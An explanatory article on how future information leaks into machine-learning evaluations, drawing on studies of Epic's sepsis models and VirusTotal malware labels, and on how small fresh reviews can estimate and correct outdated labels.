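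The 0.47 figure is probably also too low. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, and most had a relevant order even earlier, so their peak scores come from a short window. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, and the peak score of one who never had such an order could come from any point in the stay. As Do and colleagues point out, longer stays produce higher peaks by chance alone. When they gave patients without sepsis an end point matched to that of a septic patient, the AUROC for peak scores went up. The first Epic model may therefore have been somewhat able to predict sepsis before clinicians acted, though there is little sign in the Michigan data that it predicted well enough to be useful.

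### Does the second version do better?

The second version of Epic's sepsis model replaced the first one's logistic regression with an ensemble of decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. Wong and colleagues followed it in 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, starting when each began to use a tuned version. They first measured its performance up to the time a patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria, and then only up to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, if that came earlier.

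| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before Sepsis-3 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median lead before Sepsis-3 | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Median lead before the first order | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The AUROC hardly falls, so most of this model's accuracy can't come from those three kinds of order. The lead times changed less evenly. At Oregon Health & Science University the median fell by about seven hours, which suggests that much of the apparent warning there came after staff had started to investigate. The lead times also cover only the patients the model caught, at a threshold set to catch 60%. Between 13% and 26% of the encounters flagged at that threshold were septic.

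These AUROCs aren't directly comparable with Kamran and colleagues' figures, because the four-site study includes people who visited an emergency department and went home, while the earlier Michigan study covers only inpatients. A model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with pneumonia and low blood pressure, and every such pair raises the AUROC. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy of the second version on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts, and the AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Ranking only admitted patients is closer to the problem a ward doctor faces. Even so, Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, and the second did better at every site. The first version's AUROC before Sepsis-3 ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

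### One model and three definitions

Dutta and colleagues ran their copy of the model silently, so its scores could not influence anyone's orders, and checked it against three definitions of sepsis. Two of these are SEP-1, a US government standard for judging the quality of hospital care, and the Adult Sepsis Event, which public-health officials use to count cases.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
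|---|---|---|---|
| Septic encounters | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| Events that set the time of onset | Culture or antibiotics | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The model was trained on Sepsis-3 labels but did best on SEP-1. One likely reason is that SEP-1 sets the onset latest, so more of the record, including more of the clinicians' orders, was available before the cut-off. Changing the definition also changes what the model is supposed to find. The number of cases among the same patients varies by a factor of about two and a half, depending on the definition.

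The researchers also repeated Kamran and colleagues' test. When they counted only scores from before the orders for blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics, the AUROC fell slightly for SEP-1 and did not fall for the other two definitions. They conclude that the model did not perform significantly worse before clinicians recognised sepsis. For Sepsis-3 this result is weak evidence, because that definition dates onset from the culture or the antibiotics, so nearly all the scores in the main analysis already came from before those orders.

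The lactate test is more informative. Its AUROC for Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75, which looks like the pattern in the first model, but the restricted sample may also have been harder to rank. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This measure tends to rise when positive cases are more common, so the restricted sample probably contained a larger share of septic patients. That would happen if the filter kept only patients who had a lactate order at some point. The model would then have had to rank patients who all looked sick enough to test, which is harder whether or not it relied on the order.

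### Per patient or per prediction?

The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second Epic model on 31,951 hospitalisations. The model ran silently, without local tuning. Its AUROC was 0.86 when measured per patient and 0.62 when measured per prediction.

The first method used a septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and any other patient's highest score in the whole stay. It roughly measures whether the model ever gave higher scores to the patients who became septic. For the second method, the researchers took the highest score of the past two hours at each hour of a stay and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight. They computed an AUROC for each hour and averaged the results. This measures whether a doctor could use current scores to distinguish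 which patients at the same point in their stay will soon become septic.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-patient method overstates the model's performance. It doesn't count false alarms from earlier in a septic patient's stay, and most of the other patients left so soon (after a median of 4.7 hours) that the model had few chances to raise a false alarm about them. In Kamran and colleagues' inpatient data, the patients without sepsis stayed for days, so the same use of peak scores probably understated the model's performance.

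The hourly method compares patients at the same hour, so it gives the model no credit for scoring the early hours as more dangerous, even though about 72% of the sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours. The 0.62 is also not typical of evaluations that count every prediction. Wong and colleagues found values of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, with locally tuned models.

For the staff who must answer the alerts, precision matters more than either AUROC. Precision was 14.5% per patient, or about six false alerts for each true one, and about 4% per prediction, or about 24 false alerts for each true one. Hospitals often silence repeated alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the hourly AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later correct ones.

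### Advance warning of what?

The strongest evidence that a sepsis model adds warning time is the second version's AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 before the first order. The positive cases in that calculation are still patients whom clinicians later cultured and treated, so the figure shows that the model can predict a clinician's judgment, often hours ahead. Sepsis-3 labels patients whose sepsis clinicians missed as negative, so the AUROC can't show whether the model would find them. Wong and colleagues list this among their study's limitations.

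*Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* (2024) comes closer to the missing evidence. Brann, Sterling and colleagues trained a model on vital signs and the short note a nurse writes when a patient arrives. The model flagged 97.5% of the septic patients for whom staff started sepsis screening or ordered a blood culture within 30 minutes, and 76% (1,635 of 2,150) of those for whom staff did neither in that time.

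The gap suggests that the note reflects some of the nurse's suspicion, or that obvious cases are easier for both the nurse and the model. Still, 76% is far too high for a model that only repeats the decision to screen. Clinicians may have recognised sepsis in many of these patients an hour later, so they were not necessarily missed cases. The model also flagged 15% of the patients without sepsis. Some of the researchers worked for a software vendor.

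To find out whether a model detects sepsis that nobody treats, researchers need labels that don't depend on treatment. *A machine learning approach using endpoint adjudication committee labels* (2022) used an expert committee's verdicts as labels. A committee can decide that an untreated patient was septic, but only if somebody selects that patient's record for review, and it has to decide without the results of any tests that nobody ordered.

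The label's timing is another weakness. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, gave 153 clinicians descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and asked about treatment. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. An alert four hours before onset would look early in an evaluation but come three hours after the clinicians' average treatment time. All eight patients had sepsis, so the survey didn't measure how many uninfected patients the same clinicians would have treated just as early.

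Extra hours also matter more for some patients than for others. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (2025) studied 34,087 patients, about 40% of whom had only possible sepsis. It found that few of this group went on to develop sepsis and that the timing of antibiotics made little difference to them. Evidence that the alerts save lives is thin. Dutta and colleagues describe one before-and-after study in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from an Epic model. They warn that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that a hospital looking harder for sepsis finds milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no additional patients survive.

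The first Epic model seems to have added little to what Michigan's clinicians already suspected. The second flags many cases before clinicians treat them, but it also raises many false alarms. How well either model detects the condition itself is still unknown.

### When the verdict is the right target

Sometimes a developer wants to predict the reviewer's reaction. A hospital laboratory that plans its staffing needs to know how many cultures doctors will order, whether or not the patients are infected. A website may want to move comments that a moderator would probably remove to the front of the review queue. *Machine Learning Models for Analysis of Vital Signs Dynamics* (2019) explicitly uses such a target. Its model predicts sepsis four hours before the attending physician decides to start antibiotics.

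Routing patients to a clinician can work the same way. Wong and colleagues suggest using the second model's scores to put patients on a watchlist, then having a nurse check at the bedside which alerts are true. Over a whole hospital stay, staff would have to assess four to eight alerts for each correct one. If the doctor would have suspected sepsis at 6:00 and the watchlist brings her to the bedside at 3:00, the forecast of her own verdict was useful. For this purpose, the right test is whether the forecast comes before she would have acted without it.

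The arrangement is safe only while staff also keep looking at patients with low scores. If a doctor doesn't order a culture because the score is low, the patient can't meet Sepsis-3, and the low score will look correct in the record. A high score can also come to look correct, by prompting the orders that the label requires. Wong and colleagues looked for this effect and found that sepsis was no more common after the second model's introduction than before. That is reassuring about the number of labels, but labels could have moved from one group of patients to another without changing the total. The four hospital systems were already using alerts from the first model, so the earlier rate does not show what staff would have done without any alerts. A silent run avoids the problem. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions that way, but the hospitals already depended on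 the alerts for patient care.

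## How do labels from the future inflate test results?

The sepsis models picked up clinicians' suspicions through their inputs. Information from after the prediction can also enter through the training labels, which is harder to notice because every input may be correctly dated. In one test, a malware detector caught 91% of malicious files. When the researchers limited the training labels to what antivirus companies had known at the time, it caught 72%.

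### Two routes for a leak

*Leakage in Data Mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, 2011) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". Its simplest example is a model that takes the answer as an input, such as one that predicts rain from the fact that the day is rainy. Which information is legitimate depends on how the model will be used. A bank can use a customer's complaint about a fraudulent payment to decide whether to refund it, but not to block the payment, because the complaint comes later. So before checking a dataset for leakage, a developer has to state when the model will make its prediction and what will be known by then. The longer journal version, *Leakage in data mining* (2012), proposes a remedy called "learn-predict separation", which keeps anything that becomes known only after the prediction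 is due out of the learning stage.

A leak through features occurs when an input contains information that would not yet exist when the prediction is made. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, cites two examples. One model predicted hypertension from the patient's use of hypertension drugs, and Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotics as an input. Such a model can perform worse in use than one that never had the feature, because it has learned to rely on a value that is missing or incomplete when somebody needs the prediction.

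Training labels can leak future information even if every feature is legitimate. If item i arrives on day a(i), and L(i, t) is the latest verdict on it known on day t, then a developer who trains a model on day T has the labels L(i, T) for items with a(i) < T. A researcher who simulates that training years later, on day S, often has only L(i, S). The simulation leaks wherever the two labels differ. The resulting model may be very good, because its labels are better than any that existed on day T. But nobody could have built it then, so its test score doesn't describe any detector that a developer could have deployed.

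### The malware experiment

Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues measured the size of this effect in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015). They used files from VirusTotal, a website that runs dozens of antivirus products on any file a user submits. The sample was 1.1 million different programs submitted between January 2012 and June 2014. VirusTotal scanned a program each time somebody submitted it, so the data show how the verdicts changed.

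Almost all the changes were toward more detections. Among programs with more than one scan, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, and only 0.25% lost that many. Antivirus companies would rather miss a malicious file than block a harmless one, so they wait to flag a file until they are fairly sure. Of the 68,086 programs that no product flagged on first appearance, 6,873 (10%) later proved malicious, so an early "benign" label is much less reliable than an early "malicious" one.

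The researchers had VirusTotal rescan the programs for final verdicts, which they call gold labels, in February and March 2015, at least eight months after each program first appeared. They skipped programs that ten or more products already detected. A program counted as malicious if at least four of 32 selected products flagged it.

The detector was a logistic regression that used features of the program file and of what the program did when run in an isolated environment. The researchers trained the initial model on the first year of data, then retrained it every week and tested each version on the following week's files. They compared this method with two less strict ones, and used no human or simulated reviewers in any of the three.

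| How the test was set up | Detection at 0.5% false positives | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Files split at random, gold labels in training | 92% | 92% |
| Files split by date, gold labels in training | 91% | 92% |
| Files split by date, training labels as known at the time | 72% | 76% |

Detection here means recall, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign files that the detector flags. At the stricter setting, the date-split test with gold labels suggests that 9 of every 100 malicious files get through, but 28 get through with the labels a developer would have had.

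### Why splitting by date was not enough

Putting the files in date order removed only one of the 20 points of inflation. A date split controls a(i), the arrival of the items, but not the age of L. Suppose a new password-stealing program appears on a Tuesday and no antivirus product recognises it until the following month. A developer who retrains on Sunday has it in the data as "benign", so the model learns that its features are harmless, and a variant gets past the detector on Wednesday. A year later, a researcher replays those weeks in the right order but with current labels. The model now trains on the Tuesday program marked "malicious" and catches the variant, but only because the later label already identifies the first example, which was the hard part of the task.

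In a further experiment, Miller and colleagues revealed each file's gold label a fixed time after its first submission and measured detection at 1% false positives. Detection was 76% with no early release, 80% with release after four weeks, 84% with release after one week, and 92% when gold labels were available from the start. So half of the 16-point gap comes from labels on files that were less than a week old when the model was trained. These files probably resemble the next week's most closely, and antivirus companies have had the least time to study them. Training on labels from a second scan after one week would have given a detection rate below 84%, because some malware stays undetected for much longer.

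Repeated files may account for part of the gap. The researchers kept every submission of a program so that common programs would count more than rare ones. If people submitted the same program in May and June, a gold label in the May training data gives the model the answer for June. It is unclear how much of the 19-point gap comes from repeats and how much from new variants.

The small difference between the random split and the date split probably reflects the weekly retraining, since a week-old model has already seen most kinds of malware in circulation. The dates of the files matter more when a model stays in use longer. *TESSERACT* (2024), a study of bias in malware tests, notes that a random split is likely to put at least one member of every malware family into the training set, while a detector in real use meets families that are new to it. *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection*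 (2022) also found that mixing files from different periods raised measured performance significantly. *MaMaDroid* (2017) lists three requirements from the original version of TESSERACT, but they concern only the dates of the files and the share of malware among them, so a test could meet all three and still train on labels from the future.

Miller and colleagues therefore also require training labels, as well as training files, to predate the test period. A detector in live use meets this requirement automatically, because future verdicts don't exist yet. A company can save each prediction when the detector makes it and check it once the verdict has settled.

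### Why the test still needs late labels

The rule applies only to training. The latest reliable verdict is usually the best one for scoring predictions, and it can't leak into a model that has already made them.

Scoring a detector against early verdicts would penalise it for recognising malware before the antivirus companies did. With 80 simulated reviews a day and a threshold that gave 1% false positives overall, Miller and colleagues' system flagged 44% (about 3,000) of the 6,873 malicious programs that no antivirus product had flagged at first. It also flagged 2.0% (about 1,200) of the 61,213 benign programs that no product had flagged at first. According to the gold labels, 71% of these alerts were correct, but scoring by the first scans would have counted them all as false alarms.

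Waiting helps here because a program file, unlike a Wikipedia article, doesn't change in the meantime. But gold labels still contain errors. A malicious program counts as benign if fewer than four antivirus products ever recognise it. And because the products helped to set the labels, one product's false alarm can become a gold "malicious" label if enough others agree. Miller and colleagues note that this makes the products look better than they should in comparisons with the new detector.

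### How much could reviewers recover?

Without labels from the future, the detector reached 72%, and the researchers wanted to know how much a limited number of expert verdicts could raise that figure. Their system sent the reviewer the files that antivirus products had missed and that the current model scored as most suspicious, excluding those it scored as certainly malicious.

| Training labels | Detection at 0.5% false positives |
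|---|---|
| As known at the time, no reviews | 72% |
| With 10 accurate reviews a day | 77% |
| With 80 accurate reviews a day | 89% |
| With 80 reviews a day by imperfect reviewers | 82% |
| Gold labels for all files | 91% |

The sample averages about 1,200 new programs a day, so 80 reviews a day cover roughly one in fifteen. Those reviews recovered 17 of the 19 points, which suggests that a fairly small number of wrong labels caused most of the loss.

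However, the experiment simulated expert review by revealing the gold label, which was based on antivirus scans at least eight months after the file appeared. The 89% therefore depends on the assumption that an analyst could reach within the week a verdict that may have taken the antivirus industry months.

The imperfect reviewers recognised 90% of the malicious files and mislabelled 5% of the benign ones as malicious. Their mistakes were random within each class. Real analysts would be more likely to miss well-disguised malware, and the system sends them the files that the antivirus products have already missed, so even 82% may be too high. Miller and colleagues left the comparison with real reviewers to future work.

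### Later evidence

The data are from 2012 to 2014, and malware and antivirus products have changed a great deal since then, so subtracting 19 points from a current detector's score would be a mistake. No later study seems to have repeated the comparison directly, although several have examined parts of the problem.

*Don't Pick the Cherry* (2019) reports that the measured accuracy of Android malware detectors ranged from 0.68 to 1.0, depending on how fresh the VirusTotal labels were, the rule for turning scan results into a label, and the kind of attack. This supports the general concern about labels from the future, but it doesn't show how much of the range was due to the age of the labels.

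Other researchers have delayed the labels. In *Machine Learning (In) Security*, Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues (2020) cite research showing that antivirus labels may not settle until 20 or 30 days after a new threat appears. They also simulated labels that arrive a set number of days late for a large collection of Android apps. Prati and de Faria cite an experiment by Parreira and Prati with eleven datasets and seven lengths of delay, in which measured performance fell as the delay grew. The VirusTotal labels have a worse problem than delay, because new malware that passes its first scan immediately gets a wrong label, and the model trains on that label.

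Datasets with settled labels remain common. *Mitigating the Impact of Malware Evolution on API Sequence-based Windows Malware Detector* (2024) requires training files to predate test files, month by month. It also ends its collection in December 2021 because earlier work had found that malware labels become stable after about a year. *EMBER2024* (2025), a public dataset, labels each file using the most recent detections, looked up at least 90 days after the file was first submitted. Both choices give good labels for scoring. If a researcher also trains on these labels and tests on the next month's files, some of the training labels will come from after the test month. Such a test probably overstates detection rates, but it may still rank two detectors correctly if both gain equally from the better labels.

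### A length of stay known only at discharge

A recent correction in medicine concerns a model whose input features leaked information from the future. The model, presented in an August 2026 preprint, predicts whether a patient will die before leaving hospital, using a prediction point 48 hours after the patient enters intensive care. One of its inputs was the total length of the intensive care stay, which isn't known until the stay ends. Longer stays are associated with death, so this input contained information about what happened after the 48 hours.

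Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, found the mistake when they audited an earlier version of their own work, and they removed the feature. AUROC then fell from 0.853 to 0.834 for the main model and from 0.840 to 0.820 for a simpler variant. They call the drop a confounded estimate of the leak's effect because the corrected runs also rescaled the model's other patient-level inputs, so the leak may account for more or less than 0.02. Both models lost about the same amount and the main model kept its lead, so a leak of this kind can exaggerate every score in a study without changing which model scores highest.

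The researchers also left out the diagnosis codes, which the hospital typically assigns at discharge and which have no time stamp. Doctors must have made some of the diagnoses within the first 48 hours, so leaving out all the codes discards useful information, but the data don't show which diagnoses were made that early. It is safer to leave out an input whose date nobody can check when the aim is to estimate how well a model would have worked.

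### Rebuilding a dataset as it stood on a past date

To avoid both kinds of leak, a researcher has to reconstruct the past data with different cut-off dates for features and labels. An item's features should be those available when the model would have had to judge it, while its label can be any that had reached the developer by the day of training.

This invented example uses three files from an antivirus company's records. One feature is the number of computers on which the company has seen the file, a count the database updates continually.

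| File | Arrived | Verdicts, by the date they reached the developer | Computers, on arrival | Computers, today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 March 2025 | Benign, 4 March; malicious, 20 August | 2 | 9,000 |
| B | 12 May 2025 | Malicious, 15 June | 1 | 700 |
| C | 4 June 2025 | Benign, 5 June; malicious, 2 September | 3 | 2,500 |

The researcher wants to know how well a model trained at the start of 1 June 2025 would have done in the week that followed.

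1. Fix three dates: training on 1 June, testing from 1 to 7 June, and scoring on 1 March 2026, when the verdicts have had time to settle.
2. Sort the files by arrival. A and B came before 1 June and may be used for training. C belongs to the test.
3. Restore each file's features as they were on arrival, so that A has 2 computers and B has 1. Leave out any feature whose value on that day can't be established.
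4. Give each training file the latest verdict that had reached the developer before 1 June. For A this is "benign". It is wrong, but the developer would have trained on it, so it has to stay. B is still a pending item, so it gets no label, not even "benign".
5. Train the model, and use only the training files for every other choice that depends on data, such as the threshold for an alert. *REFORMS* counts even the joint rescaling of training and test features as leakage.
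6. Let the model judge C by its features on 4 June, with 3 computers, and save the prediction.
7. Score the prediction against the verdict known on 1 March 2026, which is "malicious".

The researcher can then move the training date forward a week and repeat the steps. On 8 June, C enters the training data as "benign". B gets its "malicious" label in the first round after 15 June, and A's label changes in the first round after 20 August.

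If the researcher had taken the current database and split it by arrival date, the training data would have listed A and B as "malicious" and found on 9,000 and 700 computers, respectively. The model could have learned that widespread files are dangerous, which wouldn't help it judge a file that has only just appeared. It would also have trained on two correct malware labels that no developer had on 1 June.

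Dropping A because its label on 1 June was wrong uses information from the future, since the researcher knows about the error only from the verdict in August. If one removes every file whose verdict later changed, only the labels that turned out to be stable remain, and the test becomes too easy again.

The procedure requires the old values. Guts (2018), in *Target Leakage in Machine Learning*, points out that databases often overwrite a record as later facts arrive. If the company had kept only the newest verdict on A, nobody could tell that A had once passed as benign. A developer who lacks the old verdicts can't rebuild last year's data, but can start storing each new verdict with its date, keep the earlier ones, and run the test once enough verdicts have settled.

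## How can a small fresh review measure and correct old labels?

A developer who has only old labels can estimate how many are out of date by having reviewers recheck a few hundred randomly chosen items in their present state. The share of outdated labels in this sample is an estimate of the share among the rest. The new labels can also help correct a model trained on thousands of old labels that nobody has rechecked.

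### Sampling within each old label

In the earlier example of 10,000 web pages, reviewers labelled 1,000 defective and 9,000 sound. Reviewers now have time to check 400 of those pages, so the developer draws 200 at random from each group. The reviewers judge each page as it is today, preferably without seeing its old label. They find 80 defective pages among the 200 labelled defective (40%) and 4 among the 200 labelled sound (2%).

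A plain average of the two rates would be 21%, which is far too high because the groups differ in size. Weighting each rate by its group's share of the collection gives

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%.

If a group makes up a share W of the collection, and reviewers find a defect rate p in a sample of n pages, the group adds W²p(1 − p)/n to the variance of the estimate. The standard error is the square root of the total:

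√(0.1² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 200 + 0.9² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 200) = √(0.000012 + 0.000079) ≈ 0.0096,

or about 1 percentage point. A rough 95% interval runs from 3.9% to 7.7%. The old rate of 10% is well outside it, so 400 reviews are enough to show that the collection has improved. The same sample also puts the number of wrong labels at 780.

### Where should the reviews go?

The pages labelled sound contribute 87% of the variance, even though their defect rate looks precise. Each defective page found in that sample represents 45 pages in the collection, while each one found in the other sample represents 5. If the reviewers had found 6 defective pages among those labelled sound instead of 4, the estimate would have been 6.7%. Finding two more in the other group would have raised the estimate only to 5.9%.

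More of the reviews should therefore go to the large group. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes the classical rule, Neyman allocation, which gives more reviews to groups whose outcomes vary more. If every review costs the same, the best sample size for each group is proportional to W√(p(1 − p)). This value is 0.049 for the pages labelled defective and 0.126 for those labelled sound, so 112 of the 400 reviews should go to the first group and 288 to the second.

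| How the developer draws 400 pages | Labelled defective | Labelled sound | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring old labels | about 40 | about 360 | 1.17 |
| In proportion to group size | 40 | 360 | 1.02 |
| Equal numbers | 200 | 200 | 0.96 |
| Neyman allocation | 112 | 288 | 0.87 |

The gain over equal numbers is modest. With Neyman allocation, about 335 reviews would achieve the precision that equal samples achieve with 400.

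The rule also requires the defect rates, which the developer doesn't know yet. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) suggests estimating them with a small pilot review, but warns that too small a pilot can lead to a poor allocation. Here, a pilot of 20 pages labelled "sound" would find no defects about two-thirds of the time. The rule would then assign no further reviews to that group, which causes most of the uncertainty. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) bases its allocation on a model's scores instead of a pilot and keeps at least two human labels in every group. In one of its datasets, human verdicts did not vary in the five lowest-scoring groups, so extra reviews there would have been wasted.

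If the developer wants to fix wrong labels rather than count them, the priorities are reversed, and pages labelled defective come first. Of every 100 reviews of these pages, about 60 correct a label, compared with 2 in the other group. Reviewing all 1,000 pages labelled defective would fix 600 of the 780 wrong labels. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) found that re-labelling even randomly selected items improved a model's performance.

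### Why not re-review only the model's errors?

Checking only the items where a model disagrees with the old label saves time but can miss wrong labels. The model in the page example reproduced every old label, so this method would find nothing to check and leave all 780 wrong labels in place. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) makes the general point that a model that has fitted a wrong label also predicts it, so checks based on its predictions, confidence or loss miss the error.

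The same problem distorts measured accuracy. In an example from *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021), 90% of the labels are correct and a model agrees with 90% of them. The model could be perfect and disagree only with the wrong labels, or it could be right only 80% of the time, repeating every wrong label and making its own mistakes on another 10% of the items. Suppose reviewers now check only the disagreements. If their reviews are accurate, they can raise a model's score but never lower it. They will overturn every label they check for the perfect model, correctly raising its score to 100%. For the other model they will confirm every label they check, leaving its score at 90%, ten points too high.

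Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much a selective review can miss. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels among the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Online workers checked all 5,440 flagged images and judged 2,916 labels wrong, or 5.8% of the whole set. Experts then reviewed a sample of 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged images, with at most one flagged and one unflagged image from each class. They judged 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones wrong. Since 89% of the images were unflagged, the first check had missed errors in about 14% of the whole set, which raised the estimated error rate from 6% to about 20%.

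Much of that increase depends on what counts as an error. Of the 16 percentage points for unflagged images, 9 came from images where the existing label was acceptable but another also fitted. Only 3 came from images where the other label should clearly have replaced the existing one. Flagging was still a good way to choose which labels to fix, because flagged images were 2.6 times as likely to have a problem as unflagged ones.

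A random sample doesn't protect against mistakes by the new reviewers. If they wrongly called 1% of sound pages defective, they would add about 94 pages to the estimated total and raise the defect rate from 5.8% to 6.7%. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a project to re-label ImageNet with trained annotators, who had to revise class definitions as they found new edge cases. On a set of difficult images where the AI model GPT-4o disagreed with them, the annotators accepted its answer or added it to theirs about half the time. So it is worth having two people independently judge part of the fresh sample, especially the few pages in the large group that reviewers call defective.

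### Training through a transition matrix

The fresh review also shows how old labels relate to present states, and a developer can build this relationship into training. As before, Y is the old label and Z the page's present state. For a page with features x,

P(Y = 1 | x) = a P(Z = 1 | x) + b P(Z = 0 | x).

Here a is the share of now-defective pages whose old label is "defective", and b is the same share among now-sound pages. The sepsis labels followed the same equation, except that the two shares there could vary with the patient's features. With more than two classes, the shares form a transition matrix, with a row for each present state and a column for each old label:

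| Present state | Old label "defective" | Old label "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Defective (about 580 pages) | 69% | 31% |
| Sound (about 9,420 pages) | 6.4% | 93.6% |

The matrix contains the chances of each old label given the present state, whereas the sample's 40% and 2% are the chances of a present defect given the old label. To get a and b, the developer scales the sample up to the whole collection, which gives a = 400/580 and b = 600/9,420.

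Training then works as follows:

1. The model reads a page's present text and outputs r, its estimate of the probability that the page is defective now.
2. The training program converts r into the probability of the old label, q = 0.69r + 0.064(1 − r).
3. It computes the log loss of q against the old label and adjusts the model to reduce it.
4. After training, the developer drops the conversion and uses r.

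Log loss is lowest when q equals P(Y = 1 | x), so a flexible model with enough data will converge to r = (P(Y = 1 | x) − b) / (a − b). If 10% of the pages with certain features carry the label "defective", r is 5.8%. This method is called forward correction. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) also describes a backward version, which multiplies the losses by the inverse of the matrix and can become unstable.

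The matrix is most useful when the reviewed versions no longer exist and the developer has only the present text.

The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that such corrections depend heavily on how precisely the developer can estimate the matrix. The review found only 4 defects among 200 pages labelled sound, so the true defect rate in that group could plausibly be from 0.5% to 5%. The value of a could then be between 47% and 89%. For features where 30% of the pages are labelled "defective", the corrected estimate could be from 29% to 58%.

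### When popular pages are repaired sooner

The correction assumes that once a page's present state is known, no other feature helps predict the old label. This assumption fails if editors repair popular pages sooner.

Suppose half the pages in each label group are popular and half are obscure. Editors have repaired 90% of the popular pages labelled defective but only 30% of the obscure ones, so the overall repair rate is still 60%. New defects are equally common on popular and obscure pages.

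| | Popular pages | Obscure pages |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Labelled defective | 500 | 500 |
| Labelled defective and still defective | 50 | 350 |
| Labelled sound but now defective | 90 | 90 |
| Present defect rate | 2.8% | 8.8% |
| Rate estimated with one matrix for all pages | 5.8% | 5.8% |

Both groups had the same share of "defective" labels, so a model whose only input is popularity gives them the same corrected rate. That rate is right on average, but an obscure page is three times as likely to be defective as a popular one. If the fresh review includes 100 popular and 100 obscure pages labelled defective, reviewers should find that about 10 of the popular pages and 70 of the obscure ones are defective, which would reveal the problem. The developer can then estimate a separate matrix for each group, although each estimate would use fewer reviews.

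The assumption can fail even if editors repair all pages at the same rate. Suppose reviewers labelled 30% of medical pages defective. At the usual rates of repair and decay, 40% of those pages and 2% of the other medical pages are defective now, so 13.4% of all medical pages are defective. If the model's only input is whether a page is medical, the matrix gives an estimate of 38%. The estimate is wrong because a medical page that is sound today is more likely than other sound pages to have once had a defect, and the single matrix does not account for this.

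In that case it is better to train a model to predict the old label and then convert its prediction q to 0.4q + 0.02(1 − q). This direct conversion assumes that pages with the same old label are equally likely to be defective now, whatever their other features. That is true of the medical pages but not the popular ones. The matrix is safer when the current text clearly shows whether a page is defective, since other features then matter less.

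### How well does the correction work?

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, tested a correction that uses a small set of trusted labels. They first trained a network on the untrusted labels and ran it on the trusted images. They then averaged its predictions for the images in each true class. Each average became one row of a matrix that estimates how often each true class receives each untrusted label. Finally, they trained a second network, using the matrix to correct the loss on the untrusted labels and the ordinary loss on the trusted ones.

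In one test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers changed a share of the labels in each class to another class and treated 5% of the data as trusted. The error score, which summarises test error over eleven noise levels from none to complete, was 6.6% with the correction, 53.3% without it, and 39.6% for a network trained on the trusted images alone. These conditions favour the method, because even a label that is always wrong is informative if it is wrong predictably.

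The gain was smaller on a million clothing photographs whose labels came from online shops and contained real errors. The correction reached 80.7% accuracy using all the available trusted labels, compared with 79.0% for a version that estimated its matrix without trusted labels.

A single matrix may also be wrong for labels of different ages. In *Learning from Time Series under Temporal Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Gerych and colleagues (2024) let the matrix change over time. They added errors to 30% of the labels in several datasets, with error rates that rose over time for one class and fell for the other. On movement data from wearable sensors, accuracy was 70.6% without correction, 85.1% with the better of two fixed-matrix methods and 95.8% with a changing matrix. On a sleep dataset, the figures were 68.2%, 70.3% and 70.4%, so letting the matrix change barely improved accuracy.

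For review labels, this would mean a separate matrix for each range of label ages. But the errors in this experiment depended only on class and time, so the method's main assumption held by design. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that real error rates may differ between groups of people. Long training can also undo the benefit, as it did in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

### Discarding old labels or giving them less weight

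The simplest alternative is to discard the old labels and train only on the fresh ones. In the page example, this would leave 400 labels and throw away thousands that are still correct. This makes sense if fresh labels are plentiful or the old ones carry almost no information, but neither is true here.

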